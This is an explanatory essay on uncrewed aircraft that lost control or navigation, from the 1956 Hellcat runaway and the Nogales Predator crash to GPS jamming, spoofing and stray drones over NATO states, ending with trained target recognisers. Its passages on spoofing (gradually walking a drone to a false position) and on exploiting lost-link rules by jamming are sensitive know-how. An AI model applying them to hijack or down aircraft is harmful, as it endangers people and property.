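The Navy called the Air Force, which sent up two F-89D Scorpion jets. Each carried 104 small unguided rockets, designed to be fired in volleys into formations of Soviet bombers. The crews caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet and followed it across the city, waiting for it to reach empty country. They then found that a design fault kept their automatic fire-control system from releasing rockets during a turn, and the Hellcat was turning almost continuously. They decided to aim by eye, but the Air Force had removed the gun sights a month earlier on the assumption that the automatic system made them unnecessary. Each jet fired salvos of 42, 32 and 30 rockets, according to the U.S.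 Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, and all 208 missed.

The rockets started brush fires that burned about 600 acres and threatened an explosives factory, and 500 firefighters needed two days to control them. Other rockets fell on Palmdale, where fragments went through two houses and punctured the tyre and radiator of a car that 17-year-old Larry Kempton was driving with his mother beside him. Nobody was hurt. The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel and spiralled down over the desert, where it cut three power lines, the only damage not caused by the attempt to stop it, and broke up eight miles east of Palmdale's airport.

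Without steering commands, the Hellcat wandered in wide curves while something, presumably its autopilot, kept it stable. It was not selecting actions, although the Naval Institute article jokes that it was "operating autonomously, just not by design". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* reports that experts suspected a failure of either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver. Either failure would have had the same effect, and a modern timer would have detected it.

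After losing its radio link, a modern drone would have flown a stored route back over the ocean. A cheap target drone in 1956 could not do this because it had no practical way to work out its position. But a timer could have cut the engine after a minute without a signal, wherever the drone was. The Kettering Bug had used a cash-register counter to cut its own ignition in 1918. The Hellcat was still over the Pacific when the controllers discovered the problem, so with such a timer it would most likely have come down in the sea. The timer would also have occasionally brought down a working drone when the signal faded for too long.

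O. H. Billmann, an engine company's adviser at Point Mugu in 1955, recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *When Bad Things Happen to Good Drones* that the Navy flew two piloted aircraft beside each unmanned Hellcat. One pilot steered the drone, and the other was ready to shoot it down. The accounts of the 1956 flight mention ground controllers but no armed escort. An escort could have fired over open water within minutes. But it could do little near the ground. Billmann saw one Hellcat demolish an outdoor toilet while trying to land, and another crash into a car park shortly after take-off.

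### Nogales: one lever with two meanings

A Predator B drone with a complete lost-link procedure crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The US Air Force flies this type as the MQ-9 Reaper, but this one belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which paid the manufacturer, General Atomics, to fly it along the Mexican border. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the ground station's tapes and data files, and its *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the loss almost second by second.

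The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, each with a "condition lever". Normally the pilot sat at one and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. On the console controlling the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, moving it to the middle closed the valve, and pulling it back closed the valve and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air. On the console controlling the camera, the lever adjusted the iris, the opening that lets in light. The lever usually stood in the middle, which locked the iris.

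A log listed 16 console lock-ups since December 2005, but not their causes. Before this flight, a technician could not establish a link from the pilot's console, so on the manufacturer's advice he swapped the processor cards of the two consoles. The link then worked, and the drone took off almost two hours late.

Shortly after the pilot began his second shift, at 3 a.m., his lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to take control from the camera console. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and the camera console's levers to be matched to those on his own console before the switch. He told investigators that he did not use the checklist because he was in a hurry, and the lever on the camera console was in the middle position.

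| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passed to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The data showed the lever in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared on the pilot's display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappeared |
| 03:34:11 | The drone entered a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry stopped |
| About 03:50 | The drone hit a hillside |

The crew had two minutes between the warning and the loss of telemetry. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The audible alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that the backup satellite link had dropped out. He remembered the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter to force the drone into its lost-link procedure.

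Cutting the link would have been a good decision if the consoles had been the only problem. The drone would normally have turned to a preset heading, climbed if it was below a preset height, and flown a series of stored waypoints until somebody regained contact. It could not land by itself, so without contact it would eventually have run out of fuel. But every part of this plan required a running engine. The crew might have saved the drone by pushing the lever forward, since the engine could normally restart automatically in that position, but they gave up that chance when they cut the link.

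The aircraft's backups also depended on the engine. Without the engine's generator, the drone began switching off equipment to save battery power. This included the Iridium satellite link, its backup channel for commands. The automatic ignition worked only when the Iridium system did, so one closed valve caused the loss of thrust, the backup link and the automatic restart. Nogales is therefore a clear case of common-cause failure. The drone glided down until the terrain blocked the main radio signal, and attempts to reconnect from both the original ground station and a mobile one failed.

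Air traffic controllers expected the drone to fly at 15,000 feet along the corridor it had used after earlier link losses. They lost its transponder signal and asked the pilot where it was, but he did not know. They closed the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground, though neither they nor the pilot declared an emergency. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house. Even with a working engine, it might not have come down safely, because a contractor had chosen the lost-link waypoints using a satellite-image website where some pictures were one to three years old. Customs and Border Protection had verified the waypoints on the same website.

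In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. Both criticisms are fair. The pilot had flown 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed no completed hand-over exercises, and Customs and Border Protection had agreed to let him fly only with an instructor in the room. The instructor was in a building across the airfield, and the pilot phoned him during the emergency.

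A design that uses the same lever position for "lock the camera" and "stop the engine" depends on crews never skipping the checklist. The first of 22 recommendations in the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007), a synopsis for a public meeting, was to modify the system so that crews could not shut down the engine inadvertently. A console could compare its lever positions with the aircraft's current settings and block the transfer of control until they match. DASH controllers had to match their dials by hand in the 1960s, and Predator crews still had to do the same with their levers four decades later, when mistakes were more dangerous.

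Control can also pass between programs. In 2025 a US Navy drone boat on a tow line suddenly accelerated and capsized a crewed support boat, whose captain had to be rescued. An anonymous source quoted by MarineLink attributed this and another drone-boat accident to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The companies and the Navy declined to comment, so evidence for this explanation remains limited. Drone aircraft that combine one company's autopilot with another's mission software also depend on communication between separate programs.

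### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

A second control station caused the accident at Nogales, but four years later operators used one to end an incident safely. On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds, near Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). A program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield to land, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

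The helicopter flew north-northwest instead and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Register (2010) quotes a Navy captain who said it flew 23 miles, and CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* says it was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators moved to another ground station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field, near Patuxent River.

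The link had failed, and the lost-link procedure had not run properly. The Navy explained only the second failure. In a statement quoted by FlightGlobal, it blamed a software fault that had let the helicopter depart from its stored instructions. An admiral quoted by The Register called this a "software logic flaw". Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) blames the same flaw for the loss of contact, but the Navy's wording does not support that. Another station could reconnect, so the helicopter's receiver was evidently working, and the fault that broke the link was more likely on the ground.

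The Navy also pointed out that its MQ-8Bs had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. This is not very reassuring, because lost-link software runs only after the link fails, so hours flown with a good connection barely test it. The Register describes losses of communication as routine for drones, so the Fire Scouts had probably used the procedure before, but a logic flaw may appear only when the link fails at a particular point in a flight.

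The Navy imposed operating restrictions and wrote a software fix. It also planned to resume flights at Yuma, Arizona, on 20 September, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). Moving the tests to the desert was probably as useful as the fix, because any remaining flaw could do less harm there.

### USS Chancellorsville: seventeen seconds late

Some flights leave very little time for a lost-link procedure to work. On 16 November 2013, a control team at Point Mugu, the base that had launched the runaway Hellcat, flew a BQM-74E target drone, a 13-foot jet with a top speed of 515 knots, directly at the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville*. The ship's crew was to practise tracking an incoming missile, and the drone was supposed to turn away before it reached the ship. The team ordered the turn, but the drone flew on and hit the side of the ship.

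The drone made a three-foot hole in the Navy ship and started a fire that slightly burned two sailors. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million. USNI News (2014) published the Navy's investigation report, dated 28 March 2014, and NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* summarises its findings. Malfunctioning equipment was the main cause, but both the control team and the ship's officers had missed chances to prevent the collision.

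Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019) quotes the report's findings about the equipment. Somebody had configured the control system incorrectly, which greatly increased the number of messages on its network and made it unstable. The system also used crowded radio frequencies, where interference could make drones hard to control. It had failed or behaved oddly several times that day, but the team launched anyway and did not warn the ship.

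The ship's crew did not react because earlier exercises had taught them that an incoming symbol could be harmless. When a radar briefly loses a target, tracking software usually "coasts" the track, moving the symbol along the old course until the target reappears. In those exercises, drones had turned away while their symbols continued towards the ship, but this time the symbol was accurate. Navy Matters takes the coasting as proof that the ship's radar displays always lag behind reality. A retired systems engineer who replied to the article gives a more convincing explanation. He says that tracking software coasts only when a target moves in a way the software is not tuned for, but admits that he has never worked on this radar.

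The ship's weapon system recommended firing at the drone, but nobody fired. Another reader of the blog quotes a passage from the report that may help explain the hesitation. Many sailors believed that shooting down such a drone within two nautical miles would shower the ship with fragments. At top speed, the drone would have covered that distance in 14 seconds. It hit at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later.

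The report also found that the controllers at Point Mugu were slow to react (Claims Journal, 2014). Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that nearly everyone had considered a collision extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" slowed both recognition of the problem and the response. He took administrative action against the captain and three other members of the crew, and questioned whether the control team could continue to serve the fleet.

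Harris's criticism is reasonable, but relying on people to act faster would have been a weak safeguard. In the exercise, the drone needed a command to avoid hitting the ship, so any failure of the link would cause a collision. It would have been safer to program the drone to turn away at a safe distance without a command from the ground.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024, a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone crossed the front line in eastern Ukraine, and nobody outside Russia can say with confidence why. The S-70, which was still in development, is a jet the size of a fighter and weighs more than 20 tonnes. People near Kostiantynivka saw two vapour trails converge and a flash. Videos show a jet shooting down a large drone shaped like a flying wing. The wreckage, which included parts of a glide bomb, fell on ground that Ukrainian forces controlled.

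The rest is inference, some of it strong. The attacker was probably a Russian Su-57 fighter, although Jennings cautions in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, that the video does not positively identify it. According to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, neither government had commented officially. Analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and then destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) states as fact that the drone "flew uncontrolled" into Ukrainian territory. That is the most likely explanation, but the public evidence does not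 confirm it.

Jennings took the glide bomb as a sign that the S-70 was on a combat mission. That need not contradict the Russian officials, because the flight could have been a trial in combat conditions. Citing the website Defence Blog, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* describes it as such a trial and says the pair took off from Akhtubinsk, about 600 kilometres from the front. It also relays reports that a technical malfunction had cut the drone off from its operator.

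Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* collects the views of former American officials. One thought it most likely that the Russians had lost control and sent the Su-57 after the drone. Another raised the possibility that Russia had staged the incident to plant misleading wreckage, but considered this unlikely. It seems far-fetched, since Russia would have been risking the loss of one of its roughly 30 Su-57s by flying it within reach of Ukrainian air defences.

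Earlier, in September 2009, the US Air Force had to shoot down one of its own Reapers in Afghanistan, according to Engadget. The armed escort that Billmann remembered from 1955 had the same purpose as the Su-57's missile, to bring down a friendly drone, whether or not the Russians had planned it that way.

If the S-70 did lose its link, the public evidence does not show whether it had a lost-link procedure or what that procedure was. A drone that loses only its command link should turn for home, away from the front. The S-70 was on the Ukrainian side, some 20 kilometres from the front line, when it was hit. Its procedure may have failed as the Fire Scout's did, or a fault in the flight controls may have kept it from turning. Jamming could also have blocked both its commands and its satellite navigation, and without knowing its position the drone could have made little use of a stored route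 home.

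## When the drone does not know where it is

Most military drones estimate their position by combining readings from onboard inertial sensors with radio signals from satellites. The inertial estimate gets worse the longer the drone flies, and an enemy can block or forge the satellite signals.

### Why inertial navigation drifts

Inertial navigation works out an aircraft's position from measured accelerations and turns, without outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes track which way the aircraft is pointing. Starting from a known point, a computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speed to get the distance flown in each direction. The Army's SD-5 steered itself this way in the early 1960s. Nobody can jam such a system, but it also has no outside signal to correct its errors.

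The adding up makes small errors grow. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position after time t is wrong by

½ × b × t².

If b is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position error is less than two metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Gyroscope errors can put the position further off. If the gyroscopes put the vertical a tenth of a degree off, the computer counts about 0.017 metres per second squared of gravity as forward acceleration, and after ten minutes the position is wrong by about three kilometres. On longer flights a well-designed system keeps these errors within bounds, because the direction of gravity changes as the aircraft moves round the Earth, but a gyroscope that slowly drifts keeps adding new errors.

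An error in heading pushes the drone sideways in proportion to the distance it flies. If the heading is one degree off, then after 1,000 kilometres the drone is

1,000 × sin 1° ≈ 17 kilometres

to one side of its route. The autopilot registers no problem, since by its own measurements the drone is exactly on course.

Satellite navigation removes most of this drift. A receiver times the signals from at least four satellites and converts the times into distances. Three distances are enough to fix a position, and the fourth corrects the receiver's clock. The position is usually accurate to within a few metres, and the error does not grow over time. The inertial system supplies the position between satellite readings, and each new reading corrects it. If the inertial position keeps drifting east at the same rate, good software estimates the sensor error responsible and subtracts it, so the position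 drifts more slowly if the drone later loses the satellite signals.

Early drones had no cheap, reliable way to determine their location, which Ehrhard lists among the main reasons the US Air Force was slow to adopt them.

### The Snark, December 1956

The Snark, a 48,000-pound pilotless jet, was America's first long-range cruise missile. So many fell into the Atlantic during trials that workers at Cape Canaveral joked about "Snark-infested waters". *The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004), by a former contractor on the missile range, describes the strangest loss. On 5 December 1956 the Air Force launched a Snark towards Puerto Rico, where it was supposed to turn round and come back. This was the fourth flight in a series to test an inertial guidance system, and the first three missiles had all returned.

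Radars soon showed the missile drifting eight miles to the right for every 100 it flew. That heading error, about 4.6 degrees, would have put the Snark 76 miles off course over the roughly 950 miles to Puerto Rico. The Snark then did not respond to commands to correct its course or to destroy itself. At the last tracking station, on St. Lucia, four technicians reportedly marched in a line around the safety console, each trying the destruct signal. Fighters from Puerto Rico took off too late to catch the missile. It was last seen off Venezuela, heading southeast.

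The Air Force established that the destruct system had failed because the voltage on the missile's main power line had dropped too low to switch that system to its emergency battery. Later Snarks had a second power line. The article gives no cause for the drift. CSIS's *SM-62 Snark* mentions the flight as an example of guidance systems that "were often faulty or lost power in flight", without saying which happened here. Low voltage could have upset the gyroscopes and the command receiver as well as the destruct system, so one electrical fault might explain everything. But ordinary inertial drift could equally have begun before the voltage dropped. The guidance system was inaccurate enough for that, since CSIS puts its early accuracy at 31.5 kilometres, meaning that half of all missiles would land within that distance of the target.

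The crash site is also uncertain. CSIS says a farmer found the missile in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983. According to another report, hunters found it in the state of Maranhão. But Air & Space Forces Magazine calculates that the missile had fuel for about 2,450 miles, and Maranhão is 2,800 miles from the Cape.

### The D-21 that missed a waypoint

The D-21 was a 12-ton reconnaissance drone that flew at more than three times the speed of sound. *Declassified supersonic spy drone flew multiple failed missions over China* (Hollings, 2019) describes the plan for a bomber to launch the drone, which would photograph Chinese nuclear sites, fly back over the ocean, drop its film by parachute and destroy itself. On 10 November 1969 a D-21 set off on the first of these missions and never came back.

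Investigators at first suspected that a radio beacon had failed near the recovery area. They changed their minds after tests and simulations by Lockheed, which built the drone, and Honeywell, which wrote the navigation software. *TAGBOARD* (1970), a memo from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites, explains the revised finding.

The computer worked through a list of destination points in order and could not go on to the next until it had registered the current one as reached. At point 3, 363 miles from the launch, no turn was due, and the computer only had to switch off the telemetry and the command receiver. For such points, it registered an arrival when the computed distance fell below 10 miles. However, the small computer calculated sines and cosines only approximately, which caused an error that varied with latitude and longitude and was 11.6 miles at point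 3. A drone passing directly over the point could therefore have computed a distance of 11.6 miles and might never have registered its arrival.

Telemetry supports this, placing the drone nine miles past point 3 with no sign that the computer had registered an arrival. The crew of the launching B-52 then manually switched off the telemetry and the command receiver, as a planned backup, and could no longer intervene. Without registering point 3, the computer would not have ordered the later turns. The drone should have flown roughly straight until its fuel ran out, then self-destructed as it descended through 52,000 feet.

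The rule for determining that the drone had arrived failed, although the drone was not badly lost. The memo stresses that the actual position error was smaller than the computed figures might suggest. Watchkeeper's software later failed in a similar way when it had to determine whether the aircraft had landed.

Earlier tests had not exposed the fault because the 10-mile limit happened to be wide enough on those routes. The mission planners missed it too, because they checked the flight plan on a larger computer that calculated sines and cosines more accurately. The worst error engineers could find in the Northern Hemisphere was 13.3 miles, so they raised the limit to 17 miles. They also decided to run every future flight plan through the drone's own computer before launch.

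The explanation is convincing but not certain, because according to the memo the drone may have broken up somewhere along its straight course. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Missions* (1970) reports that a 2,969-mile test flight in February 1970 validated the new software. That flight shows that the fix worked, but it is weak evidence that the old limit caused the loss, because three of the last four tests with the old software had also succeeded.

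Some evidence also suggests where the drone ended up. A National Reconnaissance Office draft dated 9 January 1970 predicted that the debris had landed about 75 miles east of the Aral Sea, in the Soviet Union. The version of 23 January omits this, and a note on the draft records an order to retrieve and destroy all copies. According to a post in the forum thread *Lockheed M-12 and D-21*, a Soviet engineer sent the Lockheed executive Ben Rich a fragment of the drone in 1986, after it had come down in Kazakhstan. That fits the prediction, but a forum post is weak evidence.

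### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation would have prevented the Snark's drift, but it gave enemies a new way to interfere. The signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are very weak when they arrive. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a one-watt jammer ten kilometres from a drone is as strong when it reaches the drone as one from a four-million-watt transmitter on the satellite would be. Navigation satellites transmit the equivalent of a few hundred watts.

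The software can usually detect jamming because the receiver reports a high level of noise and then no position at all. It can then stop using the receiver, switch to the inertial estimate and warn the operator. That estimate gets steadily less certain, but the software can keep track of how uncertain it is.

A spoofed receiver still reports a precise position, but the position is false. A Los Alamos National Laboratory report, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, describes a subtle form of spoofing in which the attacker first transmits the drone's true position and then "gradually walk[s] the target to a false position".

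Suppose a drone is flying north along a planned line, and a spoofer shifts its reported position east by one metre every second. The autopilot steers west to compensate. On the operator's screen the drone stays on the line, but after an hour it is 3.6 kilometres to the west. A check for sudden jumps would not catch this. A comparison with the inertial system might, but software designed to correct inertial drift may treat the growing difference as drift and adjust the accurate inertial position to match the false signal.

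Researchers have shown that spoofing works on real aircraft. *Taking It to the House* (Humphreys, 2012), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes the remote hijacking of a drone at White Sands Missile Range with a spoofer from the University of Texas. Humphreys said that such a device was not easy to build, but that software-defined radios were bringing it within reach of ordinary criminals. The demonstration involved civilian signals. Military signals are encrypted, so an attacker cannot simply make them up, but could in principle record genuine ones and retransmit them after a delay.

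### The S-100 in South Korea

On 10 May 2012 a Schiebel S-100, a 150-kilogram helicopter drone, flew into its own control van near Incheon, South Korea. The crash killed a Slovak Schiebel engineer and injured the two Korean pilots. North Korea had been jamming GPS since 28 April, disrupting passenger flights into Seoul's airports. AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming* (2012) says the jamming "may have contributed" to the crash.

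Schiebel confirmed that the drone had lost its GPS signal but blamed the crew for the crash. *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash* (Marks, 2012) quotes a company statement that "incorrect handling and omissions" over several minutes had led to the crash. The drone carried several inertial units that should have allowed a safe recovery. *Heli-Pacific 2012* (Shephard Media, 2012) reports that the managing director, Neil Hunter, said more mildly that the loss of GPS had helped create the conditions for the accident.

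Outsiders cannot check much of this. The fire destroyed the recorders on the drone and in the van, and Schiebel had a reason to blame the operators, who worked for a local partner. The company did not say what the pilots did wrong. Jamming probably caused the loss of signal, given the timing, but this is not certain. Raytheon UK, which sells jam-resistant antennas, put the range of the North Korean vehicles at up to ten miles. That is too short to reach Incheon, which is more than 30 miles from Kaesong, where South Korean officials located the source. But the trouble at Seoul's airports suggests that the jamming reached much further than Raytheon's estimate.

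Still, the company's account is plausible. An inertial backup can keep a helicopter upright and roughly in place for a while, but it changes how the aircraft behaves. A hovering drone that has lost its satellite signal may begin to drift, and a pilot who does not understand why may correct it in the wrong way. Several minutes passed between the loss of signal and the crash, so the missing signal did not bring the drone down by itself.

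### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA had been operating. An anonymous Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites had almost the same altitude, and that an error of a few metres explained the damage to the drone's underside, which Iran had hidden behind banners.

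American officials rejected this claim. One called it "ludicrous", according to Fox News. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* gives more detailed objections. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam its signals for a long time and then feed false positions to a receiver that used encrypted GPS. Most of the experts thought it more likely that the drone had malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. The hidden underside fits that explanation equally well. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, added that a country with such a capability would not want to reveal it.

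Iran's account has some support. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told the newspaper that it was "certainly possible" to redirect a drone through its GPS. A Russian jamming system that Iran had recently acquired might have detected the drone's transmissions, even if radar could not detect the aircraft. Iran argued that a crash after a mechanical failure would have damaged the drone more. Raduege's objection is also weaker than it looks, because the engineer did not at first know that the newspaper would publish the conversation.

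The encryption remains the biggest reason to doubt the engineer's claim. Humphreys and other researchers at Texas, who took up drone spoofing because of this incident, also found the claim hard to believe for that reason, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* by WNCG, a research group at the university. WNCG also points out that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon explained how Iran got the drone intact. The jamming part of the engineer's story is believable, but the account of a controlled landing comes from one anonymous source. A malfunction seems more likely, though it too lacks public evidence.

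### The Tu-141 in Zagreb

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Soviet-built Tu-141 drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed in a park in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. It made a crater 5.5 metres wide near a student dormitory and damaged parked cars, but nobody was hurt. According to RFE/RL, it flew over the three NATO countries for almost an hour without a response.

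The Tu-141 is an automatic aircraft of the 1970s that follows a programmed route and lands by parachute. Hina's *Prosecutor's office* (2022) reports official findings that mainly concern the last moments of the flight. The engine was no longer running. The landing sequence began but went wrong because the main parachute was not fully connected. The drone ejected the parachute and fell. It carried an aerial bomb, although the type was designed for reconnaissance.

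This explains why the drone crashed, but not why it flew to Zagreb. Brigadier Mario Pocinok, the chief air force investigator, said that when the drone began its landing sequence depended on fuel, distance flown and the settings people had entered. If it missed its turn or its target, it could have flown on until one of these conditions was met and then tried to land where it was, over Zagreb. But observers on the ground would have seen the same thing if the flight plan had contained a wrong number, and the flight recorder was too badly damaged to show which had happened. Soon after the crash, the Croatian government listed error, sabotage and intent as possible explanations, and the investigators did not choose among them in April.

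The investigators found a red star under later yellow and blue paint, Ukraine's colours, but Euronews (2022) reports that they had not conclusively determined who launched the drone. Both Ukraine and Russia denied responsibility.

### The stray drones of 2025 and 2026

Stray drones have become a routine problem along NATO's eastern border. Kommersant's *Беспилотники ВСУ попали в воздушное пространство Эстонии 39 раз за 12 дней* (2026) notes that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland regularly report them and that cases became more frequent in 2026. Many of the drones had strayed from Ukrainian raids on Russia's Baltic ports and oil facilities.

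Estonia has published the most useful figures. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) summarises a December statement by the defence minister, Martin Herem. The 39 incursions happened on only 12 days. Six drones fell on Estonian territory, including one that hit a power plant's chimney in March. In May a Romanian fighter shot one down. Most of the others stayed for a few minutes.

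Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it had not planned routes through Estonia, and nothing in the surviving wreckage contradicted it. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets nearby, so the 39 drones were at most about 2% of the total. Herem listed mistakes in setting the routes, technical faults, and Russian jamming or gunfire as possible causes, but had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia and reached Estonia on 11 November. Heavy jamming on particular nights could explain the clustering on 12 days. A small, constant failure rate could also explain it if Ukraine launched most of its drones in a few large raids.

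The true number is probably higher. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and in August people found wreckage near Aakre from a drone whose arrival nobody had recorded.

Russia's representative to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe instead accused Estonia of letting Ukraine use its airspace, according to the Russian state media report *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Nikolaev, 2026). The evidence suggests otherwise, since Estonia warned its population about most of the flights and an allied aircraft destroyed one of the drones.

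Other cases are less clear. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November, and that Lithuania told people in Kaunas, a city of about 300,000, to take shelter. NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). When a drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November, the military could not say where it had come from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

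A flight path alone seldom shows whether a drone was sent across a border deliberately or strayed because its navigation failed. A government might send one across to attack, to test the air defences or to take a shorter route, and on radar any of these flights could look like that of a drone that had lost its satellite signal. The stored flight plan is much better evidence. If any of its waypoints lie inside the neighbouring country, somebody put them there, though perhaps by mistake; if none do, the drone strayed. But investigators can check this only if the memory chip is readable, and an attack drone usually carries explosives that destroy the chip.

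### Remedies and their limits

Better inertial units drift less and need no outside signal. A good aircraft system drifts by one or two kilometres an hour, so after five hours it might be ten kilometres off. On most routes, that is accurate enough to keep a drone out of the wrong country. But such a unit can cost more than the rest of a cheap attack drone. Star tracking, which measures the direction of known stars, cut the Snark's error from 31.5 kilometres to about eight, according to CSIS. It needs a clear sky, and a low-flying drone often has clouds above it.

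Designers can also make satellite signals harder to block or forge. Jam-resistant antennas reduce their sensitivity in the direction of the jammer, and by 2012 Raytheon UK had developed one small enough for drones. An antenna with four elements can cancel at most three jammers, so an enemy can respond by using more. Some receivers use several satellite systems at once. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* identifies such a receiver in the debris of a Geran-2, a Russian attack drone. A spoofer then has to forge several sets of signals consistently, but a jammer can block them all if it covers enough frequencies.

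Humphreys's list of defences against spoofing includes using several antennas to check which direction signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, whereas false ones from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. He warned that even the best defences are not foolproof.

Terrain matching finds the drone's position from the shape of the ground below. The software calculates the height of the ground by subtracting the drone's height above it, measured by radar, from the drone's height above sea level, measured by barometer. It then compares a series of these ground heights, such as 120, 140, 190 and 150 metres, with a stored map to find the place that fits best. Over the sea or a plain, every place fits equally well. The search also has to start from a roughly correct position, or the software may match the series to a similar valley elsewhere.

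Image matching does the same with a camera and stored pictures. It works over flat land if there are roads or buildings to recognise, but it can fail in cloud, darkness or fresh snow. The pictures also go out of date.

Since every method can fail, the drone needs a rule for when its position is in doubt. Suppose that after losing its satellites a drone has a typical error of one kilometre, growing by 0.2 kilometres a minute, and that it is flying parallel to a border 15 kilometres away. A cautious rule would turn it away once three times the typical error reaches the distance to the border:

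3 × (1 + 0.2 × t) = 15,

which happens after 20 minutes. The drone does not need an exact position to do this. It needs only a compass direction that leads away from the border, and even a mediocre gyroscope can hold one for a while.

The D-21's engineers adopted two rules of this kind in January 1970. If the drone overshot a point but was still within 40 miles, the computer would count the point as reached and go on to the next. If it was more than 40 miles away and no longer getting closer, the computer would shut off the fuel, and the drone would destroy itself on the way down. Both rules would have helped in November 1969, and the first would probably have saved the mission.

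Such rules work only if the software estimates its own error realistically. Jamming triggers them, but spoofing may not, because the receiver keeps reporting a precise but false position while the drone crosses the border. An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them. If a drone ends its flight after 20 minutes without satellite signals, for example, the enemy can bring it down by jamming those signals for 20 minutes.

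## When parts of the drone's software are trained instead of written

The D-21's engineers could find the 10-mile limit in the navigation program and raise it to 17. A neural network has no equivalent line of code to correct, and its behaviour depends on the pictures or simulated flights used to train it. It can fail when it encounters something missing from that training, even if the aircraft is working perfectly.

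The two trained parts that matter most here are the target recogniser, which finds and labels objects in a camera picture, and the manoeuvring policy, which converts the drone's situation into control commands. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes an aircraft weighing about 2.9 kilograms that has both. It is meant to chase attack drones and get close enough for an explosive charge to destroy them.

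### A target recogniser

Engineers train a recogniser on thousands of pictures in which people have marked the objects. Once the network's answers match the marks well enough, they freeze its internal numbers and load it onto the drone. The interceptor's recogniser draws a box around anything it classifies as a drone and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A high score means that the picture resembles the training examples in the features the training picked out, which may not be the ones a person would have chosen. Suppose that every training picture of a missile launcher shows a desert and every picture of an ordinary lorry shows a city. Sand may then raise the score as much as the launcher does, so a lorry in the desert scores high and a launcher in snow scores low. The network will still pass a test on pictures from the same collection, because they too show launchers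 only in deserts and lorries only in cities.

Errors in the box also affect other calculations. The interceptor has one camera, so its software estimates distance from the target's apparent width:

Z = f × W / w

Here Z is the distance, W is the target's real width, w is the width of the box in pixels, and f is a property of the camera, about 1,108 pixels. A drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan is 19 pixels wide at 100 metres. If the box encloses only the fuselage and is half as wide, the software calculates 200 metres. Such a mistake can persist over many frames, and averaging them does not remove it.

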